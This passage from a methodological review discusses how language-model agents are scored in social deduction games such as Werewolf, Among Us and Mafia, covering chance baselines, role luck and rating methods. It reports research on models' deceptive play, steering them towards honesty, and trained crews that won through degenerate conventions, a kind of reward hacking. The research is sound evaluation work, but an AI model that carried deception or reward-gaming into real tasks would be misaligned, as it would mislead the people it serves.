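Identification precision also needs a chance rate. At the start of an eight-player game, a villager who assumes that everyone else is on the majority side is right about five of seven players, or 71%. Guessing exact roles is harder, so a precision of 0.65 could be good or bad depending on what players had to guess and when. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* uses a Role Hit Rate, the share of a model's role predictions that are correct, which has the same problem.

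Voting success near 1 can't mean that almost every village vote hit a werewolf, because the village would then hardly ever lose. Votes are also an imperfect record of what players believe. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that a model may follow the group, or may privately identify a werewolf and still vote for someone else to protect its cover.

One solution is to ask agents directly about their suspicions. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) records how strongly an agent suspects each player at key decision points. Its top-1 hit rate is the share of those points at which the agent's top suspect is a werewolf, so it still rises and falls with the number of werewolves left. A second measure is the agent's average suspicion of werewolves minus its average suspicion of other players. An agent that suspects everyone equally scores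 zero however many players are alive, which makes this measure easier to compare across rounds.

### Scoring decisions against skilled players

Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Survival*, argue against judging a player by survival or win rate. A poor player can win because of strong teammates, and a werewolf can survive by repeating what the villagers say while contributing little to its team. They propose putting every model in the same position and comparing its choice with that of a successful human player.

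The WereBench dataset contains more than 80 games from a Chinese television programme, with 48 players and 15 variants of the rules. Annotators reconstructed the speeches, votes and public events. A model receives the information that was public at a chosen moment and takes the view of the winning side's most valuable player. In one test it votes, and scores a point if it picks the same target as that player. In another it tries to identify the players on the opposing side. In a third it chooses the best of nine possible judgements or actions.

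A different model led each of the three tests. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp matched 78% of the human votes, ahead of Gemini-2.5-Pro at 73%. GPT-5 was best at identifying opponents, at 62%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro led the multiple-choice questions with 72%. Voting like a good player and identifying opponents therefore seem to be separate skills, although these models date from 2025.

When models are tested on fixed positions, they all face the same survivors, with the same evidence and teammates, and none can look better because the werewolves spared it. But Song and colleagues choose their human player from the winning side, which reintroduces selection, because a player can decide well and still lose, or win by luck. The most valuable player may also have been wrong, or may have voted deceptively as a werewolf, and other votes may have been just as reasonable.

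Gemini-2.5-Pro helped write the multiple-choice questions and their wrong answers, and then got the highest score on them. Human checks reduce the risk of bias but may not remove it. Song and colleagues describe GPT-5-nano's score of 32% as close to random, although random guessing among nine options would give 11%.

Fixed positions also can't measure whether a model would have persuaded anyone, because the other players' words don't change in response to what the model says. WereBench is therefore useful for testing judgement, but it doesn't replace full games.

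### Four corrections, from cheapest to most demanding

The first correction is to score each vote against its own chance rate. With $m$ wolves among $n$ living players, this rate is $m/n$ for a group's elimination and $m/(n-1)$ for a villager who doesn't vote for itself. For a seer that has cleared one living player and found no wolf, it is $m/(n-2)$. Researchers can add up these rates to get the expected number of hits in each round and plot it beside the actual number. This correction needs only the vote records, but it doesn't account for which players survived.

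Comparing first-day votes avoids most of that selection, because there has been only one night kill and the hidden side chose its victim before anyone spoke in public. Huang and Xiao used this comparison for agents with no notes from earlier games. Silent groups hit a mafia member in 7 of 25 first votes, compared with 4.5 expected by chance, a difference that could easily be luck. Huang and Xiao then ran 40 new games for each way of speaking. Simultaneous statements gave 3.2 times the expected hits, close to the original 3.0, while speaking in turn gave 4 hits, compared with 7.5 expected by chance. But first-day votes can't show whether players use voting patterns or remember contradictions, because that evidence comes later.

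To study later rounds, researchers can compare decisions made in the same game state. At a minimum, the states should match in the number of players and wolves, whether the seer is alive, and what results the seer has revealed. Asking every model about the same recorded game is a stricter comparison. Wu and colleagues did this with about 1,200 decisions from 300 human games. Song and colleagues went further by rewriting the speeches as neutral summaries while keeping the public evidence the same. The rewriting improved Gemini-2.5-Flash's decision score by 6.7% but GPT-5's by only 1.3%, so Gemini-2.5-Flash may have been more easily swayed by how the other players spoke. Elimination order can't explain the change because the survivors were the same in both versions.

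The most demanding method is to rerun games from matched states. Researchers save a game at a point such as the second morning, then play it to the end many times with only one factor changed. To test how the night kill affects later votes, they could remove a citizen who had voted for a mafia member in one half of the reruns, and a citizen who had not in the other half. Any difference in later votes would then be due to who died. The two citizens should have the same role, or the test will also measure the effect of losing a seer or doctor.

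Reruns require complete records of each agent's instructions, memory and private notes, and access to the same version of the model. They also require many starting positions, because a hundred reruns from one morning estimate the result precisely for that morning only. Researchers should therefore calculate the uncertainty by resampling the starting positions rather than treating every rerun as a separate game.

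## Among Us: task races, kill timers and meetings

The corrections so far assume that the majority side can win only by voting out the hidden side. In Among Us, crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone, and impostors can win by killing without being questioned. Many versions for language models add a time limit and give the impostors the win when it runs out. A baseline for this game therefore has to include how quickly tasks and kills happen as well as the odds of each vote.

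### A race with no deception

In a hypothetical game with five crewmates and one impostor, the impostor kills one crewmate every three rounds and wins once only one is left, so its fourth kill ends the game in round 12. The tasks take a fixed number of rounds regardless of how many crewmates are alive, and nobody calls a meeting. The crew always wins if the tasks take 10 rounds and always loses if they take 14, even though nobody lies in either case. If the impostor killed every four rounds instead, its fourth kill would come in round 16, and the crew would always win with tasks that take 14 rounds.

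Now suppose that a meeting follows each kill, takes no time and always ejects someone. Two wrong ejections and two kills bring the impostor to parity in round 6, before either crew has finished its tasks.

| Meetings | Crew's win rate, tasks take 10 rounds | Crew's win rate, tasks take 14 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| After each kill, random ejection | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| After each kill, double the odds of chance | 66.7% | 66.7% |

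The same voting skill lowers one crew's win rate by 33 points and raises the other's by 67. A wrong ejection removes a crewmate just as a kill does, so one mistake brings the impostor's win forward from round 12 to round 9. A crew with quick tasks should therefore skip every vote unless it is nearly certain who the impostor is, and few ejections may be a sign of good play.

### How the games end

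*AMONGAGENTS* (Chi, Mao and Tang, 2024) recorded how each game ended and compared GPT-3.5 with players that acted at random. Each game has one impostor and four crewmates, who have three tasks each. Some GPT-3.5 players had a planner, which let them recall their earlier plans. Each row of the table covers 20 games, so one game accounts for five percentage points.

| Crewmates | Impostor | Impostor wins by kills | Impostor wins on time | Crew wins by ejection | Crew wins by tasks | Crew's win rate |
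|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5, planner | GPT-3.5, planner | 15% | 20% | 15% | 50% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5, no planner | GPT-3.5, no planner | 25% | 45% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5, planner | Random | 20% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, no planner | Random | 5% | 55% | 25% | 15% | 40% |
| Random | GPT-3.5, planner | 50% | 15% | 35% | 0% | 35% |
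| Random | GPT-3.5, no planner | 75% | 5% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

When both sides had planners, the crew's win rate rose from 30% to 65% with no extra ejections. The whole gain came from tasks: the number of games in which the crew finished them rose from three to ten. Chi and colleagues suggest that players without a planner wandered the map until time ran out.

An impostor can win with little deception. Against GPT-3.5 crews without planners, the random impostor won 60% of games, nearly all of them because time ran out, while GPT-3.5 won 70% in the same role. Against crews with planners, the random impostor won 30% and GPT-3.5 won 35%. Replacing a random impostor with a language model therefore added only five to ten percentage points, which could easily be chance in samples of 20 games.

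*Lies We Can See* reports a similar breakdown for 192 games with six crewmates and two impostors, in which one model played both sides. The crewmates won 105 games, 98 by finishing their tasks and seven by voting. With GPT-4.1-mini, changing how the crewmates stored memories and made plans cut the impostors' win rate from 60% to 25%, but the crew never won by voting in either setting. Votes may still have mattered indirectly, since ejecting an impostor slows the killing and ejecting a crewmate brings the impostors closer to parity. In a small pilot, impostors with only a first-person view and no map killed nobody in ten games, but won one when time ran out.

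Without this breakdown, readers can easily mistake slow play for gullibility. Crewmates won 60.6% of the 640 games in *Among Them* (2025), but GPT-4o won very few of its games as a crewmate. The paper suggests that GPT-4o was the model most susceptible to deception. A crew can also lose because it works too slowly, and its win rate doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Crews that win while voting at random

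In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to play as crewmates. Their standard game has four crewmates and one impostor, who must wait between kills. Crewmates can't see what happens around them while they work on a task.

The untrained models won less than 20% of games. Training them with rewards for winning and completing tasks raised this considerably, although the trained models voted for every player with equal probability, so most of the improvement must have come from what they did between meetings. Sarkar and colleagues then added training in predicting who the impostor was, and rewarded messages that raised other crewmates' suspicion of the impostor. Crews trained this way won twice as often as crews trained only with rewards for winning and tasks.

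A crew whose trained members guessed in every vote thus reached about half of the final win rate. It had some help, because one of its four members was a separate model that Sarkar and colleagues had trained to identify impostors.

As expected, crews won more often when they had fewer tasks or more crewmates. Smaller maps also tended to help them, because the impostor had fewer chances to kill without a witness.

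Some crews found ways to win nearly every game without judging whether anyone was telling the truth. One crew learned to stay silent and vote out the only player who spoke. Another waited in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate's behaviour fixed during training, so that the others couldn't rely on a shared convention.

### The deception rating

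Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) report in *Among Us* that, compared with other models, those trained by reinforcement learning are much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. Their game has five crewmates and two impostors, with three rounds of discussion before each vote. The impostors win unless the crewmates finish their tasks or eject both impostors within 50 steps. The main experiment mixed 18 models across 2,054 games, and another 400 games used only Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4. The paper charts each model's win rate, but its text gives no overall rate for either side.

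The paper also describes the stopping rule in two ways, and a baseline has to use the rule in the code. According to the main text, the impostors win when they outnumber the crewmates, but under the instructions to the models, equal numbers are enough. The effect on the win rate could be large. In a simplified game without tasks, where each kill leads to a meeting that ejects a random player, the impostors win 62.5% of the time if they must outnumber the crew and 91.7% if they need only equal it.

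The deception rating is an Elo rating for games played as an impostor. The usual Elo formula gives the impostor's expected score, $E$, against the crewmates' average rating. After each game, the impostor's rating changes by $32(S-E)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. All ratings start at 1500, and an impostor that beats an equally rated crew gains 16 points. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define a detection rating for crewmates in the same way.

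Neither rating corrects for the advantage that the rules give one side. Suppose all 18 models were identical and the impostors won 60% of games because of the timers. Every model's deception rating would settle about 70 points above its detection rating, where the formula predicts a 60% win rate. If the impostors won 75%, the gap would be about 190 points. Both ratings also count wins of every kind, so an impostor gains deception points when the crew is slow at its tasks.

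Golechha and Garriga-Alonso do remove a constant advantage when they compare the two ratings. They plot each model's deception rating against its detection rating and draw a line with a slope of one through the point where both ratings are average. An advantage shared equally by all models shifts the line and every model's point by the same amount, so it cancels out. Most reasoning models lie above the line, so their deception rating exceeds their detection rating by more than the average for the 18 models.

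However, a slope of one assumes that a difference in skill has the same effect on both ratings. Impostors play in teams of two and crewmates in teams of five. Suppose a team is as strong as the average of its members, and one model is 200 points stronger than average in both roles. With average teammates, it would raise its team's strength by 100 points as an impostor but only 40 as a crewmate. Its ratings would drift towards those gains and place it 60 points above the line, although it is equally good in both roles. This would make strong models look like specialists in deception and make all models look similar at detection, which is the pattern Golechha and Garriga-Alonso report.

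The larger experiment in *Lies We Can See* avoids this problem because one model fills every seat on a team. Across 12 models and 1,152 games, models that won more often as impostor also tended to win more often as crewmate (correlation 0.71, 95% interval roughly 0.2 to 0.9). The result gives no sign that crewmate skill stays flat as impostor skill rises, though particular models could still have a role gap, and the games and models differ from those of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso.

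### Evidence that lying matters

Deception can still affect who wins. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested this in the sandbox of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso. Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, in this case to make it more honest. With Llama 3.3 70B, the crew won about 49% of games against normal impostors. Steering only the two impostors raised this to about 80% with one method and 95% with another.

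The researchers attribute this rise to honesty because the two methods caused no measurable loss of ability. But an impostor steered towards honesty might also kill less often or stop pretending to do tasks. It would help to break down the wins by route. If the extra wins came from ejections, the impostors probably gave themselves away in meetings, whereas extra task wins would suggest they had become less effective killers.

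*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* seems to point the other way. In 1,100 games with Llama 3.2, the number of statements of each deceptive type did not predict which side won, but the number of impostors did. This fits the number of kills required. Without ejections, one impostor needs five kills to reach parity with six crewmates, while three impostors need only two kills against five.

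The null result on deception is weaker evidence than the steering experiment. Impostors made more evasive statements in games with more ejections, so their number partly depends on how much suspicion the impostors faced. An impostor under suspicion may lie more and still lose. The paper also finds that crews with more ejections won more often, but part of that link is automatic, because every win by voting requires at least one ejection.

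*Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) measured the effect of lies on individual votes. In this early text game, players search a locked house for a key while one of them tries to kill the rest. After each murder, the players hold a discussion and vote on whom to banish. The innocent players win by escaping or by banishing the killer. When GPT-3 Curie, an early OpenAI model, controlled the players, eyewitnesses voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion but only 70% with it. They already knew who the killer was, so discussion could only confuse them. Players who had not seen the murder gained more from discussion than the eyewitnesses lost, and the killer was banished in 55% of games with discussion, compared with 33% without it.

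O'Gara also compared killers by how often the other players banished them. More advanced models were banished less often in 18 of 24 comparisons, but they let more innocent players escape in 79% of comparisons. A killer can therefore avoid banishment more often while more of its opponents win by escaping. The votes of players who had not seen the murder are better evidence, and these players were less likely to vote for the more advanced killer in 19 of 24 comparisons. Those comparisons reuse the same 16 pairings of models, so they aren't 24 independent tests.

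### Building a baseline

Researchers can separate the race from the votes in five steps.

1. Write down every timer and stopping rule. These include the length of the tasks, the wait between kills, the time limit, the rule for ties and skipped votes, and whether dead crewmates can keep working, as they can in *Lies We Can See*.
2. Classify each game by how it ended: tasks, ejection, kills or time limit. Report all four shares, and count how many impostor wins involved no meeting at all.
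3. Simulate the game with the same timers. Crewmates should go straight to their tasks and report any body they find, impostors should kill whenever they are alone with a crewmate and the timer allows it, and each meeting should eject a random living player. Players that also move at random are too weak a reference, since the random crews of Chi and colleagues finished their tasks in none of 60 games. A second simulation in which every meeting ends without an ejection shows how much random ejections help or hurt.
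4. Compare the ejections in each meeting with chance, as for day votes in Werewolf. Score meetings with an eyewitness separately, because believing a witness is easier than working out who is lying.
5. To measure the effect of lying, play matched deals in which the impostors must speak honestly or stay silent in meetings, while a fixed script controls their movements and kills in both versions. The timers and the impostors' tactics on the map then stay the same, so a difference in win rate comes from what the impostors said and how the crew responded.

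## Comparing models that played different roles

A model can win more games than another overall and still be the weaker player in every role. Suppose two models each play 100 games of Werewolf, but model A draws the wolf role three times as often as model B:

| | Wins as wolf | Wins as villager | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 39 of 60 (65%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 49% |
| Model B | 15 of 20 (75%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 43% |

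B's win rate is ten points higher than A's in both roles, but A's overall win rate is six points higher than B's. This is because wolves usually win this game, and A was a wolf in 60 games while B was one in only 20. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Averaging each model's win rates in the different roles, with the same weights for every model, removes the effect of role mix. Equal weights give A 45% and B 55%. In an eight-player game with two wolves, a player is a wolf a quarter of the time, and weighting the roles by how often they occur gives A 35% and B 45%. B leads by ten points under any weights because it is ten points ahead in both roles.

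The choice of weights can change which model ranks higher when each is better in a different role. Suppose C wins 80% of its games as a wolf and 30% as a villager, while D wins 60% and 40%. C leads by 55% to 50% if the roles have equal weight, but D leads by 45% to 42.5% if the wolf role has a quarter of the weight. Researchers should therefore choose the weights before they see the results, and also publish the win rate for each role.

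Reweighting also can't make up for a shortage of games. B's 75% comes from only 20 games. B's ten-point lead after equal weighting has a margin of error of about 14 points, so these 200 games aren't enough to show which model is better.

### How many games a comparison needs

A win rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 points after ten games and about four points after 500. Comparing two models takes more games, because both win rates are uncertain. Suppose one model's true win rate is 50% and the other's is 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a test at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

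$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50\cdot0.50+0.55\cdot0.45)}{(0.55-0.50)^2}\approx1{,}560$$

games. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. A ten-point difference, between 50% and 60%, needs only about 380 games per model.

To compare models in one role, researchers need each model to play that role about 1,560 times. A model that takes one seat in each eight-player game is the seer in one game out of eight, so it would have to play about 12,500 games to be the seer that often. Few experiments are that large. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 31,472 games with eight seats each and eight models to fill them, so each model took 31,472 seats on average, about 3,900 of them as the seer. That is enough to measure a model's win rate as the seer to within about 1.6 points.

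Counting players instead of games makes a sample look larger than it is, because everyone on the majority side wins or loses together. If one model fills all six majority-side seats in 100 games, that produces 600 wins and losses but only 100 independent results. Treating them as 600 independent results gives a margin of error of four percentage points when the true margin is ten. Elo ratings built from pairs of opponents have the same problem. A game with two werewolves and four villagers produces eight such pairs, and the same side wins in all of them.

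Resampling whole games, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues do for their ratings, avoids this error. It isn't always enough, because games can also depend on each other. Huang and Xiao's agents, for example, kept notes between games. When Huang and Xiao resampled blocks of generations instead of single games, the intervals for their comparison of group sizes widened by 17–32%.

Matched deals reduce noise by giving both models the same luck. For poker, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues shuffle the decks for 100 hands in advance and play the hands twice, with the two models swapping seats and cards. In a hidden-role game, a deal consists of each player's role, seat, name and place in the speaking order.

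Players' names and speaking order can also affect who wins. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) ran 14,000 games of a four-player version of Mafia. Detectives won 71.7% of the games in which they spoke last, compared with 64.6% overall. Players called Bob won 56.0% of their games and players called Diana won 53.8%. A model that speaks last as the detective more often than its rival will therefore look better than it is.

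Suppose models A and B play the same 400 deals as wolves, against the same opponents. Both win in 150 deals, both lose in 130, only B wins in 72, and only A wins in 48. B's win rate is then 55.5% and A's is 49.5%. With separate deals, the margin of error on this six-point difference would be 6.9 points, so B's lead could be chance. With matched deals it is 5.3 points, because only the 120 deals with different results provide evidence about which model is better. Each model would have to play about 670 separate deals to get the same precision.

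Matching games by deal improves precision more when the deal strongly influences the result. Language models' output is partly random, so two games from the same deal can quickly diverge. If their results are unrelated, matching doesn't improve precision.

### Win rate in a role minus the model's average

Besides comparing models within a role, researchers can ask which role is easier to win. Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026), in *MINDGAMES*, describe a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in which 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games. One of these was Secret Mafia, which has six players: two mafia members, a doctor, a detective and two plain villagers. To compare the roles, they define a role advantage

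$$A_{m,r}=w_{m,r}-\bar w_m$$

where $w_{m,r}$ is the win rate of model $m$ in role $r$, and $\bar w_m$ is the average of that model's win rates across all its roles.

In the opening example, both models have a role advantage of +20 points as wolves and −20 as villagers. Role advantage compares each model only with itself, so it describes the roles but doesn't reflect B's greater skill, and it can't be used to rank the models.

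In Secret Mafia, the mafia role consistently had a positive advantage, while the doctor, detective and villager roles tended to have negative ones. In Codenames, a word-association game for two teams, the role advantages were close to zero. Wang, Thöni and colleagues conclude that the mafia role has an inherent strategic advantage. Random voting also favors the mafia, which wins 87% of games with two mafia members among six players, a night kill before the first vote, the parity rule and no special roles.

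However, role advantage has the same limit as self-play win rates. The mafia may have an advantage because the rules favour it or because all the agents play badly as villagers, and role advantage can't be used to tell which, however many agents take part.

One team redesigned its agent and raised the agent's win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as mafia stayed between 88% and 96%. If the opponents were similar before and after, much of the original gap between the roles came from poor play as a villager, not from the rules. He and colleagues measure the effect of a game's rules by calculating the gap in win rate between roles when players move at random.

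Technical errors are another possible explanation. In the final stage of the competition, 50.3% of Secret Mafia games contained at least one error, such as an invalid move. The software corrected most errors, but some ended the game. The top-ranked agent in the division for small models made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129, and 61 games ended because of an opponent's error. The majority side has four of the six players, so more of its players could make an error. If one player's error makes the whole team lose, errors alone would give the mafia a positive role advantage. Restricting the analysis to error-free games could test this, but each of the top three agents in that division had only one.

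The size of a role advantage also depends on how many roles the researchers distinguish. Suppose a model wins 60% of its games as mafia and 40% in each of the three majority-side roles. Its average across the four roles is 45%, so its advantage is +15 points as mafia and −5 in each other role. If the researchers combined the majority-side roles into one, the average would be 50%, and the advantages would be +10 as mafia and −10 on the majority side.

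Wang, Thöni and colleagues also found that agents didn't play all the roles equally often. Most of the imbalance arises because the game has two mafia members and two villagers but only one doctor and one detective. The imbalance doesn't distort the role advantage directly, because $\bar w_m$ gives each role the same weight however often the agent played it.

Missing data causes a smaller imbalance. The dataset leaves out players who never took a turn, such as a villager who dies on the first night. The 882 final-stage games had 5,292 seats but only 4,716 player records, so 11% of players are missing. When a plain villager dies first, the doctor and the detective are still alive, which should help the village. Leaving out these villagers could therefore make the villager win rate slightly too low and the mafia's advantage slightly too high.

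Wang, Thöni and colleagues provide a fixed schedule of 96 Secret Mafia games for testing future agents against four reference agents. The schedule balances the seats and gives each role its natural share of the games, so differences in role mix won't distort comparisons between new agents. But each new agent plays only 32 games as mafia and 16 as the detective, which leaves margins of error of about 17 and 24 percentage points, too wide to measure how well it plays each role.

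### Separate ratings and a rating from game theory

Separate Elo ratings for each side correct for both role mix and opponent strength. In the earlier cross-play notation, the log-odds that model $i$'s wolves beat model $j$'s villagers are $b+h_i-v_j$. Researchers fit all the $h$ and $v$ values together, usually setting the average of each to zero. A model's wolf rating $h_i$ then depends only on its games as a wolf, so drawing that role more often doesn't raise it. The constant $b$ measures the wolves' advantage when average models play both sides.

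A simpler option is to give each model a single rating $s$ and use $b+s_i-s_j$, much as a chess rating might allow for the advantage of playing white. This corrects for role luck with half as many ratings to estimate. But it assumes a model is equally good on both sides, so it can't show whether the model plays one side better than the other.

In He and colleagues' tournament, the two models in every pair played each side equally often against each other, so luck in role assignment could not affect even an ordinary rating.

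Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use a different method for Werewolf, which they call game-theoretic evaluation. It is based on an imaginary game with three players. Two of them each pick a model and try to pick the better one, while the third picks the role in which to compare the models. The calculation has six steps:

1. **Win rate by model and role.** For each model, divide its wins as seer by its games as seer, and do the same for the other roles.
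2. **Differences within a role.** Subtract one model's win rate from the other's in the same role. In the opening example, the difference between B and A as wolves is 75% − 65% = 10 points. If the rules raise every model's win rate as a wolf by the same amount, the difference stays the same.
3. **An allowance for luck.** Treat each win rate as the centre of a bell curve, and replace the difference with the probability that a value drawn from one model's curve is higher than a value drawn from the other's. The wider the curves, the closer this probability is to 50%.
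4. **A role-chooser.** The third player scores the size of the difference, whichever model is ahead. It therefore favours roles that separate the models and avoids roles in which they all do about equally well.
5. **An equilibrium.** Find a set of probabilities for every combination of a role and two models such that no player, on being told its own part of the combination, could expect to do better by switching. This is called a correlated equilibrium. There are usually many, so the researchers take the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the probabilities as evenly as possible.
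6. **A rating.** A model's rating is its average result against opponents and roles drawn from those probabilities.

The researchers choose the maximum-entropy version because the more familiar Nash equilibrium could concentrate on a single role. The rating would then depend heavily on chance results in that role.

The method could account for luck better. As the paper describes it, each bell curve has a width of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the standard deviation of a single game's result, which doesn't shrink as a model plays more games. In the opening example, this width gives B a 56% chance of being the better wolf. Using the uncertainty of the measured win rates instead would give 81%, and that figure would approach 100% if B kept its lead over many more games.

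The game-theoretic rating also weights roles by how well they separate the models, not by how often players receive them. These weights depend on which models take part, so adding or removing a model can change the ratings of the others. Because the first step averages over all of a model's games, the method doesn't correct for strong teammates or weak opponents and relies on the schedule to balance them.

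### Did the choice of rating matter?

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that raw win rates mix skill with luck in role assignment, and that ordinary ratings such as Elo often do the same. They compared several methods on their 31,472 games between eight models, including two from voting theory. The Copeland score counts how many other models a model beats head to head, with half a point for a tie. Ranked Pairs orders the models by their head-to-head results, using the size of each winning margin. Both put the eight models in the same order as Elo and the game-theoretic rating.

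| Model | Elo (95% interval) | Game-theoretic rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 151 (144 to 160) | 0.10% (−0.01 to 0.21) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 124 (116 to 132) | −0.36% (−0.67 to −0.05) |
| GPT-5.2 | 122 (115 to 130) | −1.12% (−1.72 to −0.52) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 (103 to 119) | −1.31% (−1.98 to −0.64) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 (89 to 105) | −3.67% (−4.33 to −3.01) |
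| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 50 (43 to 59) | −5.23% (−6.05 to −4.41) |
| Grok 4 | 39 (33 to 48) | −5.28% (−6.17 to −4.39) |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 (fixed) | −6.78% (−7.93 to −5.63) |

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report that the game-theoretic rating had tighter intervals and separated the models better than Elo or OpenSkill, another rating system for team games. The figures in the table support this only in part. With either the game-theoretic rating or Elo, the intervals don't overlap for three of the seven pairs of neighbouring models. Only the game-theoretic rating separates Claude Opus 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Elo nearly does, and only Elo separates Grok 4 from GPT-5 mini. The researchers based their claim on a group version of Elo, whose intervals may be wider than those in the table.

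The very narrow interval for Gemini 3 Pro Preview may also come partly from the method. An equilibrium tends to consist of strong models, so the best model is probably compared with itself much of the time, and its rating in those comparisons is always zero.

Ordinary ratings can confuse skill with role luck, but they most likely produced the same order here because there was almost no role luck to correct. According to the paper, players received their roles at random, though it gives no fuller schedule. With about 31,000 seats per model, random assignment would usually leave each model's share of werewolf games within half a percentage point of 25%. If the werewolves won 43% of games, as they did in self-play under the final rules, an extra half point of werewolf games would change a model's overall win rate by less than a tenth of a point.

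The effect could be much larger in a small experiment. Over 40 games, a model could easily play werewolf 12% or 38% of the time. If the werewolves won 77% of games, that imbalance in roles alone would lower or raise the model's win rate by about seven points.

The agreement therefore doesn't show that Elo is reliable when roles are uneven, or that the game-theoretic rating is better at removing role luck. Researchers could test both claims with the same data by deleting half of one model's games as a werewolf and recalculating every rating. A rating that mixes skill with role luck should change noticeably, while one based on differences within each role should hardly change.

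Unlike a single Elo rating, the game-theoretic rating can be split by role. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did worse as seers, while GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. But a table of win rates by model and role would show much the same and be easier to check.

### Mini-Mafia: one vote and three roles

Researchers can avoid having to correct for game length and elimination order by designing a game in which neither varies. Costa and Vicente's version, Mini-Mafia, has one mafia member, one detective and two villagers. On the only night, the mafia member always kills a villager, chosen at random, and the detective always investigates the mafia member. The three survivors then speak twice each in random order and vote once. The town wins if the vote removes the mafia member, and otherwise the mafia wins.

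The detective knows who the mafia member is, and the mafia member tries to discredit the detective, so the remaining villager usually must decide whom to believe. Removing one of the three survivors at random would give the mafia a 67% win rate. But the detective and the mafia member normally vote against each other, so if the villager guesses between them, the mafia wins 50% of the time.

Costa and Vicente describe the mafia's chance of winning, $p$, with three abilities:

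$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=v\,(m-d)$$

Here $m$ is how well the mafia member deceives, $d$ is how well the detective convinces others of the truth, and $v$ is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between $m$ and $d$. If $m$ and $d$ are equal, or if $v$ is zero, the mafia wins half the games. If $d$ is 0.5 higher than $m$, the mafia wins 38% of games when $v=1$ and 27% when $v=2$.

A higher $v$, which the paper calls the ability to detect, doesn't always help the town. A villager with a high $v$ reliably follows the more convincing speaker, even if that speaker is the liar. When $m$ is 0.5 higher than $d$, increasing $v$ from 1 to 2 raises the mafia's chance from 62% to 73%.

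With ten models, the formula needs 30 values to predict the results of all 1,000 ways to fill the three roles. Costa and Vicente played 140 of these combinations, with 100 games each. To test the formula, they repeatedly fitted it to 112 combinations and predicted the other 28. The mean squared error of the predicted win rates (the Brier score) was 0.0073, 76.6% lower than the baseline's 0.0312.

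The paper describes this baseline as always predicting 50%, but the error of that prediction, calculated from the published win counts, is about 0.052. The figure of 0.031 matches the error from always predicting the mafia's average win rate of 35%, which is a harder baseline to beat. So the formula appears to do better than the description suggests. Its predictions still typically miss by about 8.5 points, while sampling error in 100 games would account for only about 4.5 points.

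The formula's largest errors came where it predicted a high win rate for the mafia. Costa and Vicente expected this, because they derived the formula as an approximation for small differences between $m$ and $d$. In every combination they tested, the same model filled at least two of the three roles, so the formula remains untested for three different models.

Mini-Mafia corrects for role mix by giving each model a separate value for each role. It found large differences between roles. As villagers, Grok 3 Mini was right 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, about what guessing would give. GPT-5 Mini was the best detective and revealed what it knew in the first round of discussion in 99.8% of games. Llama 3.1 8B, the worst detective, did not reveal its role at all in 69.9% of games. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

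The formula has no separate term for the rules, although it seems to put deceiving and informing on one scale, since $m=d$ means an even game. If the rules make it easier to convince a villager as the detective, the fit will give every model a higher $d$. The mafia won 8 of 100 games when Grok 3 Mini filled every seat and 54 when Mistral 7B did, so Grok 3 Mini's $d$ should be well above its $m$. A model with a higher $d$ than $m$ may be better at telling the truth than at lying, or it may just have had an easier job as the detective.

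This control narrows the game, so players never choose a night target, protect a partner or have to remember what someone said three days earlier. The results also depend on the instructions. When Costa and Vicente replaced their instructions of about 800 words with a 12-word version, the models' new deception scores correlated with the old ones at only about 0.5. A Mini-Mafia ranking is therefore evidence about one kind of persuasion under one set of instructions, and may not carry over to a full game.

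### Percentage points and log-odds

The same improvement in skill adds fewer percentage points when a win rate is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose the rules favour the wolves so strongly that average models win 90% of games as wolves and 10% as villagers. A better model with double the odds of winning in each role would win 94.7% as a wolf and 18.2% as a villager. Its advantage is 4.7 percentage points as a wolf and 8.2 as a villager, so it appears to be mainly a better villager. In log-odds, its advantage is 0.69 in both roles, or about 120 Elo points.

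In Costa and Vicente's results, when Grok 3 Mini played both the detective and the villager, none of the ten models won more than 20 of 100 games as the mafia member. When GPT-4.1 Mini played those roles, each model won between 20 and 58.

| Mafia member | Wins in 100 games against Grok 3 Mini | Wins in 100 games against GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 7 | 37 |
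| Difference in points | 8 | 20 |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Claude Opus 4.1's lead is more than twice as large against GPT-4.1 Mini when measured in percentage points, but about the same against both opponents in log-odds. Averaging the percentage-point differences would let the games against GPT-4.1 Mini dominate the comparison only because those opponents were easier to beat.

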